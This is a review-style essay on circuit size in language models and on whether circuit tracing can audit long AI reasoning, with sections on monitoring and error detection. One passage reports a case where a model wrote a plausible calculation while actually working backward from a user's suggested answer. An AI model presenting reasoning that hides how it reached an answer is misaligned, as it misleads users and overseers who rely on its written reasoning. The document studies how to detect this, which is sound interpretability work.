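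Backup components can make a count too low. If two heads can each supply "Mary", each looks unimportant when researchers replace it alone, as with layers that do similar work. A method that removes components one at a time would discard the first head but then have to keep the second, so it would count only one. In real models, backup heads sometimes contribute more when researchers disable the main ones. Arora and colleagues test for this by ablating the circuit itself. The one-head circuit would fail this test because the other head would still supply "Mary". If easy inputs have more backups than hard ones, the circuits for easy inputs could look smaller even though more components can produce the answer.

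Most studies average each component's scores over many prompts before choosing a circuit, so variety among the prompts can make the circuit larger than any one prompt needs. If ten prompts each depend on a different pair of neurons, a circuit that covers them all needs 20, although no prompt uses more than two. This is a realistic concern for neurons, because Li and Subramani found that neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's inputs made up only 3.9% of a typical input's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs.

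High faithfulness doesn't rule out such a mixture. Rai and colleagues found a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B from a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as that of circuits found separately for each task. Yet the circuit found for addition scored only −0.17 on the boxes. A set of hard questions may well be more varied than a set of easy ones, so researchers should find the circuit size for each input and then average the sizes.

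### Several circuits can fit equally well

A model may have more than one correct circuit to count. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this with networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then ran each circuit without the network's other neurons and connections, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

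Each circuit also had about 536 possible explanations on average. Méloux and colleagues defined an explanation as a way to read the circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' values and combined to give XOR. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, so a large language model, which has to do many things with the same components, may also have fewer than its size suggests.

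Language models show some of the same ambiguity. Makou and colleagues repeatedly searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a word from earlier in the text. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits shared only 39% of their combined connections, even when the words came from the same frequency range. The circuits were still largely interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, which suggests that many of the other connections were unnecessary.

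Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for explaining a circuit than for measuring its size. Even if 85 circuits work, the smallest has a definite number of components. But finding it in a language model would require testing an impossible number of combinations. GPT-2 Small's 156 heads and MLPs have $2^{156}$ subsets, or about $10^{47}$. Keeping the top-scoring components gives only an upper limit on the smallest size, and that limit can be far too high. Makou and colleagues compared circuits of equal size in the larger Pythia models. Circuits found with EAP-IG kept only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while circuits found by removing connections one at a time kept 79 to 99%.

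If a fast scoring method is less accurate on hard inputs, it will find larger circuits for them even when the smallest circuits for easy and hard inputs are the same size. Researchers can check for this by using activation patching to repeat the count on a sample of easy and hard inputs.

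## Do harder inputs involve more components?

It is still unclear whether harder inputs depend on more of a model's components. In the middle layers, the vectors for some complex sentences vary in more independent ways than those for simpler ones. Circuits found on harder versions of a task also often work on easier versions, but not the reverse. Both results are consistent with harder inputs needing extra components, but neither shows how many components a prediction needs. In the last layer, by contrast, harder questions produce vectors concentrated in fewer entries.

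### Sentence structure and dimensions

The evidence closest to research on human reading comes from Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*. They gave sets of simpler and more complex sentences to six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. At each layer, they took the vector at the last token of every sentence and estimated each set's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways its vectors vary. For example, points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though each has three coordinates.

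The estimate uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the vectors fill $d$ dimensions evenly, then

$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}$$

In two dimensions, a quarter of points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. In ten dimensions, only about one in a thousand do. Nearly equal distances to the two neighbours therefore indicate a high dimension.

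In ordinary text, intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, roughly where the vectors are most useful for tests of grammar and meaning. The table shows where the more complex sentences had higher dimension.

| Simpler | More complex | Where the complex set was higher |
|---|---|---|
| The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting… | The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting… | From around the peak onward |
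| The politicians advised the potters that were waiting | The potters that the politicians advised were waiting | Mostly before the peak |
| The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold | The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold | Slightly higher in most layers |

The second row is the best test of human difficulty, because both sentences have the same words and people reliably find the center-embedded one harder. But the difference in dimension disappeared after the peak and reversed in four of the six models. Baroni and colleagues suggest this is because the simpler sentence ends inside a nested clause, so its last token is the one that carries the nested structure. The clearest effect was in the first row, where "that" places each clause inside the one before. They class this as a difference in grammatical structure, not mainly in reading effort. In the later layers, dimension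 therefore depends more on nesting than on how hard people find the sentence.

They also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model's top prediction for the next token changed. The prediction changed more often for the nested sentences in the first row than for the matched sentences with "and". This difference was especially clear near the peak in four models. The other two contrasts showed no such difference.

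However, the models had higher surprisal on the more complex sentences in all three contrasts. A less certain prediction is easier to change, because a small disturbance can switch the order of two nearly tied tokens. Removing layers had similar effects when the researchers measured the change in all the probabilities, so near-ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Comparing sentences matched for surprisal would still be a better test.

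Intrinsic dimension also doesn't directly measure how many components an input uses. It is a property of a set of sentences, so a single sentence has no value to compare with its reading time. Dimensions don't correspond one-to-one with components either, since one attention head can write to many dimensions and many heads can write to the same one.

### Concentration in the last layer

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, looked at single vectors instead of sets. They took the vector after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt, and measured how unevenly its numbers share the total. One of their measures, top-10% energy, is

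$$\frac{\text{sum of squares of the largest 10\% of the numbers}}{\text{sum of squares of all the numbers}}$$

If a vector has ten numbers, one equal to 3 and nine equal to 1, its top-10% energy is 9/18, or 0.5. Raising the largest number to 9 increases this to 81/90, or 0.9. A more concentrated vector is called sparser.

The vectors became sparser on average in all four of their comparisons, which used several Qwen and Llama models.

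| What made the input harder | How they varied it | What else may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| More complex reasoning | Maths problems at graded levels | Topic, wording and length |
| More wrong answers to choose from | 10, 15 or 20 options | Length |
| Conflict with known facts | A true or false passage before the question | How unusual the text is |
| Longer context | About 8,000 to 64,000 tokens | Length |

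The trend is much weaker for individual problems than for groups of them. With Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between difficulty level and sparsity exceeded 0.89 on a set of 500 maths problems, but this figure was probably calculated from the averages for the five difficulty levels. For individual problems in a larger collection, the correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was 0.13 in the 3B model and 0.27 in the 1.5B model, so difficulty accounted for about 2% and 7% of the variation. At layer 8 of the 1.5B model, the correlation was slightly negative.

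A set of vectors can become sparser while its intrinsic dimension rises. For nonzero $s$ and $t$, vectors of the form $(t, t, t, t)$ have four nonzero entries, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single value determines them. Vectors of the form $(s, t, 0, 0)$ have only two nonzero entries, but their intrinsic dimension is 2 because $s$ and $t$ can vary independently.

A sparser vector also doesn't mean that fewer components produced it, because a hundred heads could all add to the same entry, or one head could add a little to every entry.

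Unfamiliar text may explain these results better than difficulty does. Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 1.5B to complete "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". When a related sentence about bananas came first, the largest 5% of the numbers held 57% of the energy. When the unrelated word "Promotion" came first instead, that share rose to 76%. The question was the same and the second prompt was shorter, so extra reasoning and extra length can't explain the increase.

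Jin and colleagues propose that familiarity matters because of how models learn. In their account, a model first learns to rely on a few strong features, and its vectors become sparser. With more practice, it spreads the information over many features. The model gets no such practice with inputs unlike its training data, so their vectors stay sparse.

To test this, they trained small transformers on an artificial network of facts that followed logical rules. In the largest model, top-5% energy rose from about 27.5% to 31.8% over the first 1,300 training steps, then fell to 27.8% by step 5,000 while accuracy stayed high. At step 2,500, its vectors were slightly sparser on harder questions, with top-5% energy of 29.6% on easy questions, 29.8% on medium and 30.1% on hard. The smaller models showed no consistent pattern.

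The rise and fall during training is consistent with the account, but the mathematical argument for it doesn't match the experiment well. Jin and colleagues attribute the early phase to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a model's weights, but they trained these models without it. Their proof also concerns the average size of the numbers in a vector. If every number shrinks by the same factor, that average falls but top-10% energy doesn't change.

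The questions labeled hard don't require longer reasoning either. They depend on rules with only one or two steps, while the medium questions depend on rules with at least three. The hard questions are harder because several answers often fit the facts, so the model may simply be less certain.

Uncertainty could make the last vector sparser in another way. Macocco and colleagues (2025) found that dimensions with unusually large values in language models push predictions towards frequent tokens. If a model predicts frequent tokens more often when it is uncertain, the values in those dimensions could grow and dominate the vector, even if the number of components behind the prediction stayed the same. Comparing easy and hard questions on which the model is equally uncertain would test this.

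### Active features and units

A sparse autoencoder lists the features active in a vector, so it seems to offer a more direct count. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, show the number of active features in Pythia 160M rising from 103 for the simplest text to 394 for the most complex. But their method sets this number. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, first rated the complexity of many texts from 0 to 10. A probe then learned to predict the rating from the language model's vector, and a formula converted the prediction into a number of features:

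$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s(c - 0.5)}}$$

Here $c$ is the predicted complexity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s$ controls how steeply $k$ rises with $c$. The autoencoder keeps the $k$ most active features. A text with a higher predicted complexity therefore gets more features whether or not it needs them.

Yao and colleagues report that the adjustable autoencoder rebuilt the model's vectors more accurately than autoencoders with a fixed number of features, which the method did not guarantee. This suggests that complex texts benefit from the extra features. It would be fairer to count the features each text needs for the same reconstruction accuracy, just as circuit sizes should be compared at the same faithfulness. That count would still measure how many features it takes to describe a vector, not how many affect the prediction.

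Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to find the features that determine which continuation of a garden-path sentence a model prefers, and so which reading. Most of the active features supported one reading, but some supported the other. Ambiguous sentences could need more features than clear ones because the model keeps two readings open. Testing this would require counting the features used for each ambiguous sentence and for a matched unambiguous one.

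The number of units behind a prediction also depends on training. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a transformer from units that represent simple conditions, such as "A and not B". In one version, changing a single concept meant editing a median of 562 units that were active together. In another version, trained with a penalty on units whose activity was correlated, editing one unit was enough, and the model predicted text about as well. Oskin says the explanation of a single prediction shrinks from "a thousand small pieces" in an ordinary transformer to a short list of operations.

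Two models can perform equally well with very different counts, so easy and hard inputs need to be compared within the same model. A smaller count also doesn't always mean a simpler computation. In Oskin's second version, each unit drew on about 15 inputs instead of 2.

Oskin also found that, in the version without the penalty, features tied to particular words usually occupied single units, while abstract concepts were spread over many. Text that depends on abstract concepts might therefore involve more units. But abstract text isn't always difficult, and a center-embedded sentence about potters and politicians can be hard to read without being abstract.

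### Using an easy circuit on a harder task

Circuits are more relevant to this question because researchers choose their parts by their effect on the prediction. Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on a harder or easier version. One task was the example in which John gives something to Mary. In the harder version, John and Mary give a drink to a third person, Sam, and the model has to supply his name. The researchers also varied how many boxes a model had to keep track of and how many numbers it had to add.

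They scored connections with EAP-IG and kept the top 5% for each circuit. The table shows each circuit's faithfulness on its own version of the task and on the other one. A score above 1 means the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

| Model and versions | Easy circuit on hard version | Hard circuit on hard version | Hard circuit on easy version | Easy circuit on easy version |
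|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two or three people | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two or three people | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 Small, two or three people | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two or eight boxes | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two or eight boxes | 0.68 | 1.06 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adding two or three numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

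In Llama, the circuit found with two people recovers little more than half of the model's behaviour with three, but the circuit found with three works on both versions. This may be because the harder version needs everything the easier one does, plus some extra connections. The results for boxes are similar, but adding a third number makes no difference.

Because every circuit in the table has the same size, the table can't show how many more connections the harder version needs, if any. Rai and colleagues have released their scores for ten circuit sizes, and other researchers could use these to estimate how large a circuit each version needs to reach the same faithfulness.

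Some of the drop with three people probably comes from longer text. Rai and colleagues also added a sentence to the two-person version, saying that Mary was talking on the phone. This doesn't change the answer or how to work it out, but in Llama the original two-person circuit became less faithful. It scored 0.83 on the longer prompts, compared with 0.98 for a circuit found using those prompts.

The contrast prompts also differ in how many names the researchers replaced, with one in the two-person prompts and two in the three-person prompts. Replacing the extra name could by itself involve more components.

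Adding boxes also doesn't make the task harder for every model. Qwen2.5 7B answered 68% of the two-box questions correctly and 98% of the five-box questions. If the versions were ranked by this model's errors, the five-box version would be the easier one, and the circuit found on it would count as the circuit for easier inputs.

### Different circuits for the same mechanism

The model may process easy and hard inputs in the same way even if they give different circuits. Makou and colleagues tested this with word frequency, using the task in which Pythia models copy a word from earlier in the text. Circuits for rare words were slightly larger than circuits for common ones, with 4.9% of the connections compared with 4.1% in the 410-million-parameter model, and 3.2% compared with 2.5% in the largest. People also read rare words more slowly, so circuit size seems to be linked to how difficult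 a word is for people.

But the circuits were not all equally faithful. The search removed a connection if its removal changed the model's output by less than a fixed threshold. If the same disturbance changes the output more for rare words, the search will keep more connections for them, even if the smallest faithful circuits are the same size for rare and common words. The pattern was also inconsistent. In the smallest Pythia model, the circuits for rare words were smaller than those for common ones. In a second task, matching verbs to subjects, circuits for rare nouns were not systematically larger.

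The extra connections did not seem to be specific to rare words either. Makou and colleagues added connections that appeared in the circuits for only one frequency range to the connections shared by all ranges. This improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81 to 97% as much as on the range the added connections came from. Two searches on the same range also produced circuits that differed almost as much as those from searches on different ranges.

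To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. They confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and their methods detected the difference in all six. This makes the result for rare words more convincing, though the methods could still have missed a small effect.

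Makou and colleagues' results also show how circuits can transfer better in one direction than the other, even if harder inputs don't use a separate mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the size of the rare-word circuits, which are larger and so contain most of the connections that common words use.

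The circuits in the table are all the same size, so that explanation doesn't apply directly to them. But a fixed-size circuit can still include or leave out useful connections partly by chance. The two addition circuits share only 36% of their combined connections, yet each works as well on the other version as that version's own circuit. The results with three people are therefore suggestive, but showing that harder inputs need more connections would require comparing circuit sizes.

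### A direct test

None of these studies compared circuit size at a fixed faithfulness with how hard people find a sentence. A study could do this by adapting the relative clauses from the reading experiment by Nusbaumer and colleagues. People read "leaves" more slowly after "The violinist that the conductor followed" than after "The violinist that followed the conductor".

The two versions have the same words, so their length and word frequencies match. The researchers would create many pairs and keep only those where the model's surprisal at "leaves" is nearly the same in both versions, for example within 0.2 bits. This selection might remove the pairs that people find hardest, so a new group would read the remaining sentences and answer a question about each.

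To find the circuits, the researchers would measure the model's preference for "leaves" over "leave". The contrast prompt would change "violinist" to "violinists" in both versions, so each prompt would differ from its contrast by exactly one word. They would leave out pairs in which the model's preference differed greatly between versions or was weak, because a weak preference makes faithfulness scores unreliable.

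They would then find a separate circuit for every sentence and record the smallest number of components needed to reach 85% faithfulness. They would repeat the count at other faithfulness targets and check a sample of pairs with activation patching.

The number of pairs needed depends on the average difference in circuit size, $\delta$, and on how much the difference varies between pairs, $\sigma$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number is about

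$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose the harder version needs 3 more components on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. These figures are invented, and a small pilot study would provide better ones. The formula gives $7.84 \times 100/9 = 87.1$, so the researchers would need about 88 pairs. Detecting an average difference of 1 component would take nearly 800 pairs.

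With 88 pairs and an average difference of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 2 components. That would be evidence against an average increase of 3 components but would not rule out an increase of 1.

Even these pairs are not perfectly matched. In the easier version, the noun "conductor" comes just before the verb, and the model has to avoid treating it as the subject. In the harder version, the word before the verb is "followed". This difference could change the circuit's size for reasons unrelated to how hard people find the sentences.

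The researchers could therefore test whether the pairs with the largest slowdown in human reading also have the largest difference in circuit size. The position of the nearest noun couldn't easily explain such a relationship, because it changes in the same way in every pair. Counting the active features at the same position would show whether their number rises with difficulty even when circuit size doesn't.

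## What the findings imply for circuit analysis of complex reasoning

Nobody can yet check a long piece of AI reasoning by explaining its circuits. The main obstacle is the number of predictions to explain, not any proven growth in the circuit behind each one. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it answers, each a separate prediction, and a person can need hours to understand the circuit for one token. Software can now describe a circuit for a few cents, but researchers have tested it mostly on short prompts, and the labels it produces leave out a lot.

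### From hard inputs to unreadable circuits

The worry that circuit analysis won't scale often rests on an argument like this:

1. The reasoning that people most need to check is difficult.
2. More difficult inputs need larger circuits.
3. Larger circuits take people longer to understand.
4. People therefore can't check the most important reasoning by examining its circuits.

The claim that difficult inputs need larger circuits is unproven. Circuits from harder versions of a task often work on easier versions, but not the reverse. This is some evidence for the claim, but nobody has tested whether circuits of equal faithfulness are larger for inputs that human readers find harder. Within one forward pass, a circuit also can't grow larger than the whole model.

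The number of components in a circuit is only a rough guide to how much effort it takes to understand. Larger circuits probably take longer, other things being equal, but 200 neurons with clear roles may be easier to follow than two attention heads whose roles nobody can describe.

The conclusion could be true even if harder inputs never needed larger circuits. On long enough problems a model has to write out its work, and every token it writes is another prediction to explain. The size of the model limits how large a circuit can be, but there is no comparable limit on how many tokens the model can write.

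### Four quantities that could grow

The work of explaining a chain of reasoning depends on four quantities: the size of each circuit, the number of predictions, the number of distinct circuits, and the human effort each circuit takes. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens, every prediction depends on a circuit of 50 components, and a person needs two hours to understand each circuit. The chain then involves 10,000 passes and 500,000 components, counting repeats, even though no circuit gets larger. The table shows how the total work changes under different assumptions, all invented.

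| Assumption | Circuits to explain | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token needs its own explanation | 10,000 | 2 hours | 20,000 hours |
| The same, but circuits take twice as long to understand | 10,000 | 4 hours | 40,000 hours |
| Circuits that people already understand cover 95% of tokens | 500 | 2 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Only one token in 100 needs an explanation | 100 | 2 hours | 200 hours |
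| Software explains every circuit and a person reads a summary | 10,000 | 1 minute | 167 hours |

One person working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to do 20,000 hours of work. Doubling the effort per circuit increases the total, but whether an auditor can skip 99% of the tokens affects it much more.

Skipping most tokens is reasonable in principle, since most of a written solution is routine, but it is hard to know which tokens matter before explaining them.

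The number of distinct circuits is harder to estimate because it depends on which type of component is studied. Li and Subramani found that heads and MLPs recur across a task's inputs far more than neurons do. An auditor who works with heads could therefore reuse many explanations, but one who works with neurons would keep finding new circuits. Some of these may be different samples of the same mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words.

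Explaining each prediction separately also doesn't show how the predictions depend on each other. A circuit for token 9,000 takes the earlier text as given. If that token depends on a number the model wrote at token 4,000, the auditor has to explain that number too. A chain of 10,000 tokens has almost 50 million pairs in which the later token could depend on the earlier one. Most pairs probably don't matter, but an auditor needs a way to find the ones that do.

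### What circuit tracing has achieved

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed attempt to explain a commercial model's reasoning. They built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, and tested the explanations by suppressing or strengthening groups of features in the model itself. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

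Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that analyzing a circuit took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Several known failures are more likely in long reasoning. A graph explains one output token, so it helps little when a conclusion depends on several sentences and no single token is decisive. The researchers had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens. Tracing also loses information at every step, so errors build up over long internal chains. If an answer depended on three tokens and each had an independent one-in-four chance of a useful graph, an auditor would get useful graphs for all three only about one time in 64. The chances are probably not independent, since some kinds of prompt suit the method better than others, but the success rate for single predictions still overstates the rate for whole chains.

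Circuit analysis can reveal when a model's written reasoning differs from how it reached its answer. In one case, a model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it can't do reliably without a calculator. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a normal calculation, with 0.8 as the cosine, but the graph showed that it had reached 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model's answer away from 0.8. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model actually taking the root of 64.

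This is good evidence that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached a number, and that a circuit can reveal the misrepresentation. But Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about what they would find and knew which number to examine. The graph also doesn't show why the model used the hint, because the method doesn't explain why the model attends to some tokens and not others.

A simpler experiment revealed much of the same problem. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. An auditor who suspected that the hint influenced the answer could have discovered this without a graph. The graph was mainly useful for showing the backward division.

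Even a graph built for the right token can misrepresent the model's steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested a small Boolean model whose true computation was known. A cross-layer transcoder, the type of tool that Lindsey and colleagues used, could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step paths. It matched the model's behaviour without showing how the model produced it. The usual training penalties for using many features can encourage this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but the problem would be worst on inputs that need many steps. A study could then wrongly conclude that harder inputs have simple circuits, when the tool had removed the intermediate steps.

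### Automating the explanations

Most of the human effort goes into working out what features mean and sorting them into groups, such as a "Texas" group in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that this takes one to two hours per attribution graph by hand. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from texts that activate it and then group the descriptions.

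Describing a graph with 40 to 80 features cost about $0.05, and describing one with about 585 features cost about $0.60. The cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of features, so if harder inputs needed circuits twice as large, it would about double. That is a much smaller problem than doubling a researcher's hours. At these prices, describing 10,000 graphs would cost between $500 and $6,000, excluding the computation needed to build them.

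The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely and strengthening them made it more likely, so the groups affected the answer in the way their labels suggested. These tests used only Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and questions whose intermediate step the researchers already knew.

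Comparisons with human work are less conclusive. Patel and colleagues used 15 graphs that people had already annotated. They gave another language model a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and asked it to pick the feature that belonged to the group. It picked correctly 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automated groups of similar size. This test favours the pipeline, which formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions. People may also have grouped features by their role in the graph, which the pipeline does not use. When the test used texts instead of feature descriptions, the scores were equal at about 82%. On arithmetic, the automated labels were too coarse to reveal the structure that earlier researchers had found.

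*ADAG*, by Arora and colleagues, uses more information about each neuron's role. It measures which input tokens affect the neuron and which outputs the neuron promotes, then groups neurons that are similar in both ways. One language model writes a description of each group, and another uses it to predict the neurons' effects. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured effects. On the state-capital task, descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for human labels. For effects on the output, the automated descriptions scored 0.81 and the human labels 0.65. The system generates several descriptions and keeps the highest-scoring one, which probably gives it some advantage.

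*ADAG* also found groups of neurons behind a harmful-advice failure in Llama 3.1 8B, and changing their activity changed the behaviour. This example is closer to what an auditor needs than the state capitals task. But the researchers started from a known failure, so the result doesn't show that the system would find an unknown one.

Searching for unknown behaviour is a different problem from describing a chosen graph. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for short passages from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting they were, and examined the top 10 by hand, judging two of them interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model wrote "Fork", although the prompt was about a highway and had not mentioned water. The model may have been preparing to name a river. Such screening makes a large search practical, but nobody checked how many of the 990 excluded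 graphs were interesting, which an auditor looking for rare deception would need to know.

Circuit analysis remains mostly untested on long reasoning. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports low confidence that its automated pipeline would work on long chains of thought or adversarial prompts without changes.

### Detecting errors without reading the circuit

An auditor might not need to understand each circuit if faulty reasoning produces attribution graphs with a recognisable shape. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each written step of a solution. They then trained a classifier to predict whether each step was correct, using properties of its graph such as the number of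 active features, the layers they were in and how densely they were connected.

The table gives the results as AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how many correct steps the classifier flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of errors.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Correct steps flagged |
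|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
| Boolean logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| Primary-school maths | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors that simpler measures miss. Zhao and colleagues also corrected some faulty steps by changing individual features, so at least part of what they found affects the reasoning.

The false alarms would make the method hard to use for auditing. Only 0.2% of the steps in the Boolean task were wrong. In 10,000 such steps, the classifier would catch 19 of the 20 errors but also flag about 7,900 correct steps. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more errors.

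The signs of error also differed between kinds of task, so a classifier for arithmetic mistakes can't simply be used on another kind of reasoning. A deceptive step may contain no mistake, so an error detector may not flag it. To detect deception with this method, researchers would need many labelled examples of deceptive and honest steps from the same model. Zhao and colleagues think the method needs too much computation for routine checking and present it mainly as a research tool.

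### Training models to have smaller circuits

Researchers can also change the model to make it easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. On simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which closes quoted text in code with the matching quotation mark, had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

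For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model less capable. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, larger models improve this trade-off, so a larger sparse model can be both more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights. Since the tasks were simple, the results don't show whether circuits stay small on hard inputs.

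A replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, raises the more basic problem that a circuit may not reflect what the model does. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it also found a circuit for a rule that the model had no reason to have learned, which was to predict "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. That circuit had about 30 nodes and was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

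Another test used sentences with two names in which the right pronoun matched the first name. The names in the search data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many searches found a circuit that failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. These circuits were small and easy to read, but they described a rule the model wasn't using. The flaw is in the search method and not necessarily in sparse training, but it means a smaller circuit is only progress if it behaves like the model on new inputs.

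*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tried to explain individual weights across all of a model's training text, not just one task. If this worked at scale, researchers would have fewer distinct circuits to explain, because they could explain a weight once and reuse the explanation wherever that weight matters.

### The effect of attention type

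Ordinary models may also differ in how widely they spread a computation. In standard attention, every head has its own keys and values, the vectors that determine which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them. In grouped-query attention, which most leading models use in some form, several heads share one set of keys and values. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia models, which use standard attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to disable to cause 80% of the possible damage to performance on each task.

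| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who received a gift | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Easier facts, known to every model in the family | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |
| All facts the model itself knows | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between families is much larger than the difference between sizes, so more parameters don't automatically spread a circuit over more heads. In Qwen, the most important head also stayed the same for easier and harder facts. Venkatesh argues that this stability would help safety monitoring, because a monitor built on one set of inputs would be more likely to work on others.

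But the number of heads that must be disabled to break a task doesn't measure how many heads perform it. In the larger Qwen models, the critical head for facts was in the first layer, where damage can affect every later layer, so disabling it could break the task even if other heads perform it. Disabling a shared set of values also affects every head that uses it, seven in Qwen2.5 7B, so the head counts for the two model families may not be comparable.

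The comparison has other weaknesses. The two families had different training data, and the factual-recall prompts had different formats. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper gives both one and eight as the number of heads needed to disrupt factual recall. A fair test would train two otherwise identical models with different types of attention and compare their circuits at equal faithfulness.

The results for Pythia 6.9B are also evidence against the idea that harder inputs need more components. It took 93 heads to disrupt the easier facts but only 4 for the full set, which included harder ones. The model's confidence may simply have been lower on the harder facts, so less damage was enough to change its answers.

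### Full explanations or coarser tools

Researchers who expect circuit analysis to keep up with complex reasoning can point to the rapid fall in the cost of annotation. A task that took hours in early 2025 cost cents by August 2026. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* (2025) made circuit-tracing tools available for open models, and researchers from five organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals. Better AI annotators should also help, and developers could choose architectures that are easier to explain.

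They also have a good argument that simpler tools can't replace circuits entirely. A probe can test whether a model represents a quantity, but someone has to think of the quantity first. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. They first tried probes and patching without an attribution graph and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. With the graph, they found the right ones, such as the number of characters left on the line.

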